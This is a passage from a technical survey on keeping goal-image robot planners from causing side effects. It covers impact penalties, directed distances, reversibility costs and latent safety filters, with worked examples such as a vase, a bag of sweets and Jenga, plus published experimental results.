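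Another objection is that impact penalties may fail in worlds where small causes have large effects. If every movement changes the future, the agent is penalised for everything it does and may choose to do nothing. If the penalty's weight is lowered enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. SafeLife is a partial counterexample, because its patterns are chaotic and the penalised agents still worked. But those agents stopped moving at higher weights, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be narrow. A designer who lowers the weight step by step could go directly from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

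Perhaps the most serious objection is that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. The controller may prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen. Attainable utility can weight some goals more than others, but then someone has to decide what matters, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

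It also matters whose options the penalty protects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that penalties based on future tasks and on attainable utility both protect the agent's own options. For this reason, Klassen and colleagues counted the goals that other agents could no longer achieve. If the robot warms the milk, it can still arrange the counter in every way it could before, but the owner may no longer be able to drink the milk.

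Lindner and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for the penalty, as a sign that the system should ask a person. This would suit the mug task well, because the robot would need to know only that a plan would make many other scenes unreachable, not whether anyone minds losing the vase.

### An impact penalty for a latent planner

A search, mainly of preprints from 2025 and 2026, found no goal-image planner with an impact penalty, though an older one may exist. Related systems use similar components for other purposes. *WhatIf* (2026) uses a world model to predict how a failed attempt would have gone with other actions, which helps the robot plan its next attempt and avoid collisions. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a planner can get from one latent to another within a given number of steps, but uses it only to help reach the goal.

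The penalty itself is easy to write down. Let $\hat z_T$ be the last latent that the world model predicts for a plan and $\tilde z_T$ the one it predicts if the robot does nothing for $T$ steps. Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the latents of some auxiliary goal images, and $n(z, g)$ an estimate of the number of steps from $z$ to $g$. Adding relative reachability to the usual terminal cost gives

$$J = D(\hat z_T, z_g) + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(\gamma^{\,n(\tilde z_T,\, g_i)} - \gamma^{\,n(\hat z_T,\, g_i)},\; 0\big).$$

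For example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.95$ and that every auxiliary image shows the vase whole and is 10 steps away if the robot does nothing. A plan that lifts the mug over the vase leaves the arm farther away, so each image takes 14 steps to reach. The penalty is $(0.60 - 0.49)\lambda = 0.11\lambda$. A plan that breaks the vase puts all the images out of reach, so its penalty is $0.60\lambda$, even though the formula has no term for the vase.

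An impact penalty applied only to the last latent gives little protection against a near miss, such as pushing a vase to the edge of the counter and back, because the last latent is unchanged. Applying the penalty at every step would barely help, since a vase near the edge is still only a few steps from its old place.

To predict what happens if the robot does nothing, the planner can run a rollout in V-JEPA 2-AC with the null action, a list of seven zeros. It needs only one such rollout each time it replans, since all candidate plans share it. The planner could also add null actions to the end of every candidate plan to predict whether a mug left half over the edge of the shelf will fall. Five extra steps would make a one-step search take six times as long, or about a minute and a half instead of 16 seconds.

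Current models may predict inaction poorly. In *DWM*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tilted the Push-T task so that the block slides by itself, and LeWM's success fell from 94 to 32 percent. A lack of examples was not the cause, because success was still only 30 percent after they retrained LeWM with 30 percent of the data showing the block sliding under a zero action. Their own training method, which separates what the world does from what the action adds, cut the one-step prediction error by 90 percent but raised success only to 44 percent.

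Their model has an extra output for the changes that happen regardless of the action. This output may not work as a baseline, because the training objective only makes it stable across actions and different between scenes. The objective doesn't require it to match the true result of doing nothing.

A model can also predict movement where there is none. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), one learned model predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 centimetres without contact. If that error affects only the null rollout, the planner may penalise the robot for leaving the vase where it is, but much of the error cancels out if it affects both rollouts equally.

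If the null rollout, the prediction of what happens when the robot does nothing, starts from the current camera image, the baseline includes all earlier damage, and the robot has no incentive to put right what it has knocked over. If the baseline starts at the beginning of the task, the first photograph can serve as the baseline as long as nobody else changes anything. Once someone does, no camera image shows the right baseline, and the robot has to infer what the counter would look like now if it had never moved.

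*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what happened can't answer this kind of question in general, however accurate it is. Suppose a hidden disturbance $U$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the result of action A is $U$. The result of action B is $U$ in one version of the world and $1 - U$ in another. Both versions produce the same data, because each event shows the result of only one action. But if A gave 0.9, B would have given 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

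The paper also offers a correction for cases where actions and disturbances act as separate forces over a short time. With the null action written as $\varnothing$ and the model's prediction as $\mu$, the estimate for one step is

$$\hat z_{t+1}(\varnothing) = z_{t+1} + \mu(z_t, \varnothing) - \mu(z_t, a_t).$$

The observed result $z_{t+1}$ includes the effect of the disturbance, and the model estimates how the results of the two actions differ. In four simulators, this method raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent. It can fail when objects come into contact abruptly, as they do when the arm hits the vase.

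**Choosing the auxiliary goals.** Krakovna and colleagues sampled 10 goals at a time from states the agent had visited, and a robot could similarly use frames from its own recordings. But recordings from a kitchen without a vase would not protect the vase, because the robot could not reach those scenes whether or not the vase was broken. Pictures of this counter with its objects in various places would be better, though they would still miss anything the camera can't show, such as a crack at the back of the vase.

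**Estimating the distances.** Ordinary latent distance is a poor estimate of the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Breaking a vase may change the latent only slightly, so the planner would treat the scene with the whole vase as close by, even though the robot can never get back to it.

Some results are more encouraging. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that the raw latent cost often guides a planner well when the goal is near, so auxiliary images close to the current scene may be easier to judge. In the two-room world, Singh changed only the planner's objective and raised success on distant goals from 26 to 98 percent, or from 14 to 70 percent with the original authors' trained model. A score that reflects how far the robot has to travel can therefore work with an existing world model, at least in a toy world where every move is reversible. For the vase, the score would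 also have to depend on direction, because a vase can break in a single step but can never become whole again.

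## Reversibility costs and distances that depend on direction

A directed distance can represent a change that goes only one way, because it may have one value for going from A to B and another for going from B to A. The standard example counts steps. Write $d^*(s, g)$ for the smallest number of actions that take the world from state $s$ to state $g$, and set it to infinity if no sequence of actions does. If a robot arm can push a vase off the counter in three movements, then

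$$d^*(\text{whole}, \text{broken}) = 3, \qquad d^*(\text{broken}, \text{whole}) = \infty.$$

Mathematicians call a distance that can depend on direction a quasimetric. It is never negative, it is zero only from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality $d(s,g) \le d(s,y) + d(y,g)$, since a robot can always go to $g$ by way of $y$. An ordinary distance must also be symmetric.

### What a symmetric distance gets wrong

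*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that no symmetric latent distance can equal $d^*$ in a world with one-way changes. If one action leads from $s$ to $g$ and nothing leads back, $d^*$ is 1 in one direction and infinite in the other, while a symmetric distance is the same in both. Kobanda and Radji (2026), in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces*, prove a version that doesn't depend on counting steps. It covers any score that is finite exactly when the robot can get from the first state to the second. If such a score is symmetric, it is finite in both directions or in neither, so the robot must be able to get back from any state it can reach. Both results apply to the L1 and squared distances between latents.

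The proofs are short, and they leave open the possibility that a symmetric distance could deter a planner from breaking a vase. One that put whole and broken vases very far apart would do so, though it would overstate how hard a vase is to break. Training on recordings tends to produce the opposite error, understating how hard a broken vase is to restore. Some recording may show a vase going from whole to broken in three steps, but none will show the reverse, so a symmetric distance that fits the recordings puts the two scenes three steps apart in both directions.

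More accurate predictions would not solve this. *Reinforced Planning* also proves that two world models can predict equally well and still disagree about which of two goals is closer. Suppose a latent has two numbers, and scene A differs from the current scene by (1, 0) and scene B by (0, 1). Multiplying the first number by ten everywhere and adjusting the predictor to match leaves every prediction as good as before, but makes A ten times as far away as B.

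### How networks learn a directed distance

A network can be directed by construction. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, propose a simple formula for this. A network turns the current scene into a list of $n$ numbers $x$ and the target scene into a list $y$, and the distance is

$$d(x, y) = \alpha \max_i\, [x_i - y_i]_+ + \frac{1-\alpha}{n} \sum_i [x_i - y_i]_+,$$

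where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Only numbers that have to fall on the way from $x$ to $y$ count. For example, let $\alpha = 1$ and give the whole vase the list (0, 3) and the broken one (100, 0). From whole to broken, only the second number falls, so the distance is 3. From broken to whole, the first number falls by 100. No finite list produces an infinite distance, so 100 has to stand in for "never".

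The training signal comes from step counts. If a robot passes through one scene and reaches another $k$ steps later, the distance from the first to the second is at most $k$, and may be less because the robot may not have taken the shortest route. These upper bounds are not enough, since a network could satisfy all of them by setting every distance to zero. Steccanella and colleagues prove that the true step distance is the largest function that obeys the triangle inequality, is zero from each state to itself, and is at most 1 between states a single action apart. Their method, MadDist, approximates this function by fitting distances to the step counts, penalising any that exceed them, and pushing randomly chosen pairs of scenes apart towards a fixed maximum.

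This is a sensible default for the vase. A recording of an accident puts an upper limit on the distance from whole to broken, but no recording limits the distance from broken to whole, so the push can increase it.

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) applies the idea to LeWM, the small world model described earlier. It adds a symmetric part to the directed distance and fits the sum to the number of steps between scenes, using only pairs in the order they occurred. Its push towards larger distances is weaker. The push applies to scenes from different recordings and penalises only distances below a margin proportional to the length of the training clips. With short clips, the network may learn only that a whole vase and a broken one are at least a few steps apart, with no difference between the two directions.

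### What directed distances did for planning

Researchers built these distances to help planners reach goals. The table compares two ways of scoring the same kind of plan. Both use the cross-entropy method and a LeWM-type world model.

| Task | Source | Latent distance | Directed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, goal 25 steps away | *Reinforced Planning* | 84% | 100% |
| Two-Room, goal 100 steps away | *Reinforced Planning* | 13% | 73% |
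| Cube, goal 100 steps away | *Reinforced Planning* | 58% | 78% |
| Reacher | *Reinforced Planning* | 99% | 88% |
| Reacher | Bai and Xiong | 95% | 97% |
| Push-T | Bai and Xiong | 86% | 69% |

The gain is largest where straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far the agent must travel, as when a wall separates it from a nearby goal. Even there, the gain depends on the world model. With a second model, PLDM, success on the distant Two-Room goals fell slightly, from 52 to 49 percent. The Cube figures also call for caution, because a robot that did nothing succeeded in 45 percent of those trials.

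A good estimate of time is not always a good guide for a planner, as results on Push-T show. On recorded pairs of scenes, Bai and Xiong's directed distance correlated at 0.91 with the number of steps between the scenes, compared with 0.79 for latent distance. But the planner using directed distance failed after touching the block in about 14 of 50 trials, compared with 6 for latent distance. Bai and Xiong conclude that fine control of the block's position and angle depends on details that a step count leaves out.

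The evidence that these gains come from direction is mixed. When Bai and Xiong replaced their directed distance with a symmetric one trained on the same step counts, success on Push-T fell from 69 to 55 percent. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, found a similar advantage in a maze, where a directed distance succeeded in 63 percent of trials and a symmetric one in 49 percent. They saw an advantage even where going and returning should take equally long, and suggest that a directed formula helps by making the network more flexible. Steccanella and colleagues took an older symmetric method and made only its distance directed. In a giant maze, with short recordings that the method had to combine, success fell from 58 to 22 percent. MadDist, which also changes the training, reached 99 percent.

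An agent in a maze can always walk back, but Steccanella and colleagues also built small worlds with one-way changes, such as a key the agent can pick up but never drop, and a cliff that returns the agent to the start if it falls. MadDist estimated the true distances more accurately than the methods they compared it with, and its lead over a symmetric method was especially large in the cliff world. This is the most relevant result for the vase, though the network received the agent's exact coordinates instead of camera images.

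### Turning a goal distance into a reversibility cost

The same network could supply a reversibility cost, a penalty for entering states from which it is hard or impossible to return to earlier ones. None of the papers on directed distances uses them this way, so the designs below combine published parts and use invented numbers.

The simplest design measures the distance from the last predicted state back to the start:

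$$J = d(\hat z_T, z_g) + \lambda\, d(\hat z_T, z_0).$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent of the starting scene. The weight $\lambda$ has to stay below 1. If moving the mug between the counter and the shelf takes 18 steps in either direction, the cost is 18 for leaving it on the counter and $18\lambda$ for delivering it, so with $\lambda$ above 1 the robot would do better to stand still.

If the distance were exact, the first term alone would protect the vase. The photograph shows the vase whole, and no sequence of actions can restore it once it is broken, so a plan that breaks it would end infinitely far from the goal. Progress with the mug could not offset that, though it could when the planner counted patches.

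The second term helps with things the photograph doesn't show. The first term still gives the robot a reason to remove a newspaper that isn't in the photograph. But putting the newspaper on a chair adds only a few steps to the distance back, while shredding it makes that distance infinite. The robot would still be meddling, but the owner could get the newspaper back.

However, like the unreachability penalty, the second term is the same whether one vase is broken or two. Once a vase in the goal image is broken, the first term is infinite for every plan, so the robot gets no guidance even for the mug. Relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the robot can reach a set of reference states, avoids the second term's problem.

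Take ten reference photographs of the counter in different arrangements. Four of them show the vase whole, and each of these is 5 steps away if the robot does nothing. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a scene 5 steps away has a reachability of $0.9^5 = 0.59$. Breaking the vase reduces this to zero for all four photographs and leaves the other six unchanged, so the cost is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.59}{10} = 0.24.$$

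If the robot instead moves the vase, so that each of the four scenes is 7 steps away, their reachability is $0.9^7 = 0.48$ and the cost is $4 \times (0.59 - 0.48)/10$, or about 0.04.

This would not work with a symmetric distance. If the broken vase is three steps from the whole one, then by the triangle inequality the pieces are at most $3 + 5 = 8$ steps from each of the four photographs. Each photograph's reachability from the pieces is then at least 0.43.

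| What the plan does to the vase | Steps to each of the four scenes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 5 | 0 |
| Moves it | 7 | 0.04 |
| Breaks it, exact directed distance | infinite | 0.24 |
| Breaks it, symmetric distance | at most 8 | at most 0.06 |

With the symmetric distance, smashing the vase costs barely more than moving it.

A discount of 0.99 separates damage from delay much better than a discount of 0.9. At 0.9, breaking the vase has about five times the reversibility cost of moving it. At 0.99, the costs are 0.38 and 0.008, a ratio of about 50. But the higher discount also requires more accurate distance estimates from the network. If the network estimates 100 steps when the true distance is infinite, the cost of breaking the vase drops from 0.38 to 0.23 at a discount of 0.99, while the same error has almost no effect at 0.9.

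### Learning reversibility from the order of events

A simpler clue to reversibility is the order in which scenes appear. In recordings that contain both, a broken vase comes after a whole one. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network to give each state $s$ a number $h(s)$ that tends to rise over time. In one version, the network maximises the average over recorded steps of

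$$\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] - \lambda \big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big]^2.$$

The first part rewards increases, and the second keeps the numbers from growing without limit. To see the effect, take recordings that contain only two states, A and B. If a share $p$ of the steps go from A to B and the rest go back, the best difference is

$$h(B) - h(A) = \frac{2p - 1}{2\lambda}.$$

The difference is zero when a change happens equally often in both directions ($p = 0.5$) and largest when the change never reverses ($p = 1$).

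Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent breaks any vase it walks into. They trained the network on 4,096 recordings of an agent that moved at random. $h$ stayed flat while the agent walked around, and rose by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase. It therefore tracked the number of broken vases, although the network was never given a definition of a vase. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent can push boxes but not pull them, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

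They then trained an agent to reach a goal, with a penalty for each large jump in $h$. The agent broke fewer vases but also reached the goal less often. Some of that drop may have been unavoidable, because each square had an even chance of containing a vase and the researchers did not ensure that a clear path existed.

For a latent planner, the increase $h(\hat z_T) - h(z_0)$ would be an easy cost to compute, since it needs one number per state and no reference photographs. But $h$ can track anything that changes steadily. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the image, $h$ rose with the clock at every step, though most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. In a kitchen, a lengthening shadow could have the same effect. $h$ also depends on the recordings used to learn it. If they came from a workshop that practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, $h$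 might treat a whole vase as the later state, and the cost would then penalise breaking a vase less than repairing it. Rahaman and colleagues used random movements partly to avoid this, since such movements almost never mend anything, but they also leave much of a complex world unexplored.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) compares pairs of scenes instead. Its precedence estimator is a network that predicts which of two scenes from a recording came first. The score for a pair is the share of cases in which one scene comes after the other. Suppose a vase breaks after the fourth frame of a ten-frame recording. The broken vase comes later in all 24 pairings of a whole-vase frame with a broken-vase frame, so the score is 1. If a mug starts on the counter and switches between counter and shelf at every frame, the shelf comes later in 15 of 25 pairs, so the score is 0.6. A score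 near one half suggests a reversible change.

An agent can use the score as a penalty while it explores, or refuse any action that scores above a threshold. Grinsztajn and colleagues' controllers never failed and caused no side effects in synthetic tasks, without access to a reward.

The estimator's weakness is that events can always happen in the same order for reasons unrelated to physics. If people demonstrate how to put a mug on a shelf and then stop recording, the mug is always on the counter first and on the shelf later. The estimator would give this move the same score as breaking the vase beyond repair, even though the mug is easy to put back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) make a related criticism in *Learning to Undo*, that the estimator can overfit to the habits of the agent that collected the data.

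Their own method skips the classifier. After action $a$ in state $s$, it waits to see whether the agent returns to $s$ within $K$ steps. It sets $y = 1$ if so and $y = 0$ if not, and updates a running estimate of reversibility:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha y.$$

The agent loses $\lambda(1 - \Phi)$ points for the action. The program also rolls the agent back to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected.

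| Version | Falls per episode, cliff world | Illegal actions per episode, taxi world |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Complete method | 0.004 | 0.07 |

The rollback accounts for the whole improvement, and the reversibility penalty alone did slightly worse than using neither. This may be because a fall in the cliff world loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start. An agent that steps off the cliff from the starting square is back where it was after one step, so the estimator records the worst move in the game as perfectly reversible. Sorstkins and colleagues also say that frequent resets make the penalty unreliable.

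A planner with a world model can discard a plan before carrying it out. As long as the model predicts the damage, this has much the same effect as undoing the plan afterward, which a robot cannot reliably do in a real kitchen. The estimator would be hard to transfer because it depends on detecting an exact return to the same state, and two camera images are almost never identical.

People can also judge which states are reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents PAINT, which trains a classifier on states that people have labelled reversible or irreversible. The robot uses the classifier to check whether its current state is irreversible and, if so, asks for help. A person watching the recording can tell that someone could fetch the mug back but no one could mend the vase. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first one by repeatedly halving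 the recording. A recording of 1,000 steps needs about ten labels.

### A cooked egg and a bottle of medicine

All these methods measure whether a change can be undone, which is a different matter from whether anyone wants it.

Cooking an egg is irreversible but wanted. If three of the ten reference photographs show a raw egg and are each 5 steps away, the penalty for frying it is $3 \times 0.59/10 = 0.18$ at a discount of 0.9, almost as large as the penalty for breaking the vase. A directed distance could partly fix this by letting the planner drop every reference photograph that can't be reached from the goal image. This would remove the photographs with the raw egg, since no robot can turn a fried egg back into a raw one, but keep those with the vase.

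The planner would then stop protecting the newspaper. The newspaper is missing from the goal image, and a robot can't produce one from an empty counter, so the planner would also drop the photographs that show it. Again, the images alone can't show which change the owner wants.

The opposite problem is a penalty that is too small. Suppose a robot tidies someone's heart tablets away from the bedside table into a high cupboard. It could bring them back in a few movements. If the move puts four of ten reference scenes 17 steps away instead of 5, the penalty is 0.04 at a discount of 0.99. The penalty for breaking a cheap glass that appears in four photographs would be 0.38, about nine times as much. Like the impact penalties described earlier, this one is based on the robot's options, so it stays small even if the owner needs the tablets at night and can't reach the cupboard.

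A robot can avoid the reversibility cost by replacing what it breaks. If it breaks the vase and sets out an identical one, it is back within 5 steps of all four photographs, so its cost is zero. In a home with a cupboard full of spare vases, the network might even learn from recordings that a broken vase is about 40 steps from a whole one.

A subtler error arises when actions have random outcomes. Steccanella and colleagues define their distance as the fewest steps that could lead to the target with any probability above zero. If gluing a handle back on a cup works one time in a thousand, the whole cup still counts as a few steps away. Relative reachability averages over outcomes, so it would normally rate the whole cup as hard to reach, but a planner that computes it from this optimistic distance would treat the repair as easy.

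### Recordings in which nothing breaks

A learned distance is most reliable between scenes that often occur close together in the recordings. Destrade and colleagues expect theirs to be less accurate between distant states, because training samples few such pairs and the signal grows weak far from the goal. A reversibility cost depends on these long distances, since it must distinguish a scene that takes 60 steps to regain from one that can never be regained.

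Recordings from careful operators contain no broken vases. MadDist pushes apart random pairs of scenes from its data, but it can't do this for a scene that never occurs there. The network will still return a distance for that scene, but training doesn't determine whether the distance is 4 or 100. As with a learned guardrail, the search will tend to favour plans for which the distance happens to be low.

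Adding reversed recordings to the training data would make this worse. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) uses them because, for many tasks, a finished scene is much easier to disrupt than to produce. The robot starts with the finished scene, disturbs it at random, and learns the task from the reversed recording. This can work for a bottle cap, because a robot that can unscrew a cap may also be able to screw it on. But a reversed recording of a vase breaking shows the pieces flying back together, and its step counts would put the intact vase three steps away from the broken pieces.

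The world model can mispredict an outcome before the distance is measured. In *Reinforced Planning*, LeWM sometimes predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even though the gripper had missed it. A model trained without examples of breaking glass might similarly predict that a vase will slide aside when the arm hits it. The reversibility cost would then be low, because it would measure the distance back from an intact vase. Retraining LeWM on the robot's failed attempts made it predict false grasps much less often and raised success from 92.7 to 95 percent. Correcting the vase prediction in the same way would require recordings of vases breaking.

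## Showing the planner examples of damage to avoid

Anyone who records vases breaking can also label which images show damage. A network trained on these labels can then steer the robot away from damage specifically, whereas an impact penalty discourages change in general.

### The failure set and the point of no return

The failure set contains the states that count as damage, and a plan must not enter any of them. For a robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets, the set contains every state in which sweets have fallen out.

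A robot that watches only for those states reacts too late. Suppose it has just yanked the bag up by its closed end. Nothing has spilled yet, but the sweets are sliding, and neither slowing down nor turning the bag will keep them in. This state belongs to the unsafe set, which contains every state from which the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, showed how to estimate both sets from camera images. They call the result a latent safety filter, and it works as follows:

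1. Record the robot's movements, including accidents, and train a world model on the recordings.
2. Label the images as safe or unsafe, and train a small network $\ell$ that gives a latent $z$ a positive number if the scene is safe and a negative one if it shows a failure.
3. Compute a safety value $V$ for each latent by trial and error inside the world model, so that the robot doesn't have to spill any more bags.
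4. When the robot is at work, predict the latent that its next action would lead to. If the safety value there is above a small margin, let the action through. Otherwise replace it with the action that leads to the highest safety value.

The safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the predicted latent after action $a$. The maximum assumes that the robot does its best from now on, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. In a simplified version of the sweets example, $\ell$ is 1 or −1 and there are only three states:

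| State | $\ell$ | Best state the robot can reach next | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest | 1 | bag at rest | 1 |
| Bag pulled up too fast | 1 | sweets on the table | −1 |
| Sweets on the table | −1 | sweets on the table | −1 |

The classifier $\ell$ rates the second state as safe, but $V$ doesn't. When the bag is at rest, the robot can therefore do anything except yank it.

The equation alone doesn't fix the value of the bag at rest. Because the robot can leave it there for ever, any number from −1 to 1 would satisfy the equation. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a version with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, which has a single solution:

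$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\}.$$

A running penalty adds up harm, so enough progress toward the goal can outweigh it. The safety value, however, turns negative if there is a single bad moment, even if the robot later repairs the harm. Yanking the bag would still have a negative value if the robot could sweep the sweets back into it. Placed after a goal-image planner, the filter would act much like a `dont-disturb` condition, because it takes priority over the goal and applies at every step.

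### Driving, clutter and an open bag of sweets

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter, which worked from images and the car's heading, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that had the car's exact position. From 250 starting points where a collision was still avoidable, the image-based filter's own steering avoided it 240 times, compared with 246 for the other filter.

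Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the training data. The new filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision, because its world model had no data on turning right.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them. The arm's controller had already learned the task with a penalty for toppling. The table shows the results from 50 starting arrangements. The risk filters estimate the probability of a failure and intervene when it exceeds a threshold.

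| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty did not stop the unfiltered controller from toppling blocks when this helped it lift the green one. In one recording of a failure, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

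The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed careful lifts and 150 showed spills. They labelled the images by hand. To get a careless robot, they secretly sealed the bag's opening so that nothing would fall out, then trained a robot to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end.

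Without the filter, this imitation-trained robot spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. The filter cut this to 4 of 15, and in three of those the robot lost a single sweet. That is a 63.6 percent fall in safety violations, though 15 runs are too few to make the figure very precise. A second robot, which had learned from careful demonstrations, lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

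When the filter steps in, it hands control to a fallback trained only to avoid failure. The fallback may prevent a spill by never letting the robot lift the bag, so the task is never completed. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead look for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the safety value high enough. This requires a safety value that falls gradually as danger approaches, but a classifier tends to jump from safe to unsafe at the last moment. They smoothed the classifier during training and also trained the safety value on actions the task calls for, such as grasping the bag. On a real arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38 to 80 percent.

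### One picture to reach and another to avoid

A latent safety filter covers the kinds of damage labeled in its training data, and it must be retrained to cover a new kind. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by supplying a picture while the robot is in use. The owner of a goal-image robot could then supply one picture of the scene to reach and another of a scene to avoid. Unlike the goal image, the picture to avoid applies at every step, and AnySafe intervenes before the scene becomes too similar to it.

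Write $z_c$ for the latent of the picture to avoid. AnySafe replaces the classifier with

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. $P$ is a small network, the failure projector, that keeps only the features relevant to failure. A scene counts as a failure if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which Agrawal and colleagues set using pairs of images already labelled as similar or not. In training, any image from the recordings can serve as the picture to avoid, so one filter learns to handle them all.

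The patch counts from the earlier glass and mug example show why the projector matters. Suppose the owner photographs a toppled glass while the mug is still on the counter. The harmless starting scene differs from this photograph in 4 patches, while a scene with the glass toppled and the mug on the shelf differs in 12, because the mug has moved. A similarity threshold high enough to allow the first scene would therefore miss the accident in the second. The comparison has to ignore the mug, but nothing in the photograph indicates this.

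Agrawal and colleagues tested the driving filter on 50 pictures of what to avoid. It misclassified 8 percent of unsafe states as safe with the projector and 48 percent without it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle misclassified 4 percent. When each filter steered the car from 250 starting points from which it could stay safe, AnySafe kept it safe in 92 percent of runs and the fixed-obstacle filter in 91 percent.

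AnySafe was tested on a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely to sweep chocolates across a table, while a picture showed where the chocolates must not go. In 30 replayed sweeps towards forbidden regions, the chocolates came closer than allowed less than 2 percent of the time. AnySafe also detected a forbidden region lying between two others, which three separately trained filters all missed.

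However, the picture has to resemble something in the world model's training data, and the projector needs its own detailed labels. For the chocolates, these labels came from the objects' positions in 300 recordings. A projector trained this way can compare where things are, but nothing in that training makes it preserve information about whether a vase is cracked. As with the goal image, someone has to specify separately what matters in the picture.

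### World models that predict a safe outcome

A filter can prevent only the damage that its world model predicts. Seo and colleagues give an example in which the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent and measure how much the predictions disagree, written $u$. The safety classifier then becomes

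$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative if the scene shows known damage or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. They choose the threshold so that the filter rarely flags familiar situations.

An experiment with the simulated car shows how much the original filter depends on examples of failure. The training data contained 1,000 careful drives, which never became unsafe, and a varying number of random drives, some of which ended in failure. The table reports balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe states equally, so guessing scores 50 percent.

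| Random drives added | Original filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

With no examples of failure, the original filter did no better than guessing. The uncertainty-aware filter did much better, and a few examples of accidents were enough to improve it further.

Disagreement is a weaker substitute for examples on harder tasks. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41 percent of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30 percent with the original filter and 20 percent with the uncertainty-aware one. A version trained only on successes, which had to detect every failure by its unfamiliarity, failed in 28 percent. The best filter also made the arm more hesitant, raising the share of trials that ended in neither success nor failure from 1 to 8 percent.

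The gain was larger on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed in 82 percent of replays with the original filter and in 8 percent with the new one. The training data included 90 recordings of collapses.

Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch in the car's way that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. If recent errors are large, their filter considers a wider range of possible next states around the predicted latent $\hat z$ and uses the worst of them:

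$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z\rVert \le q} V(z),$$

where the radius $q$ grows with the errors, up to a fixed limit.

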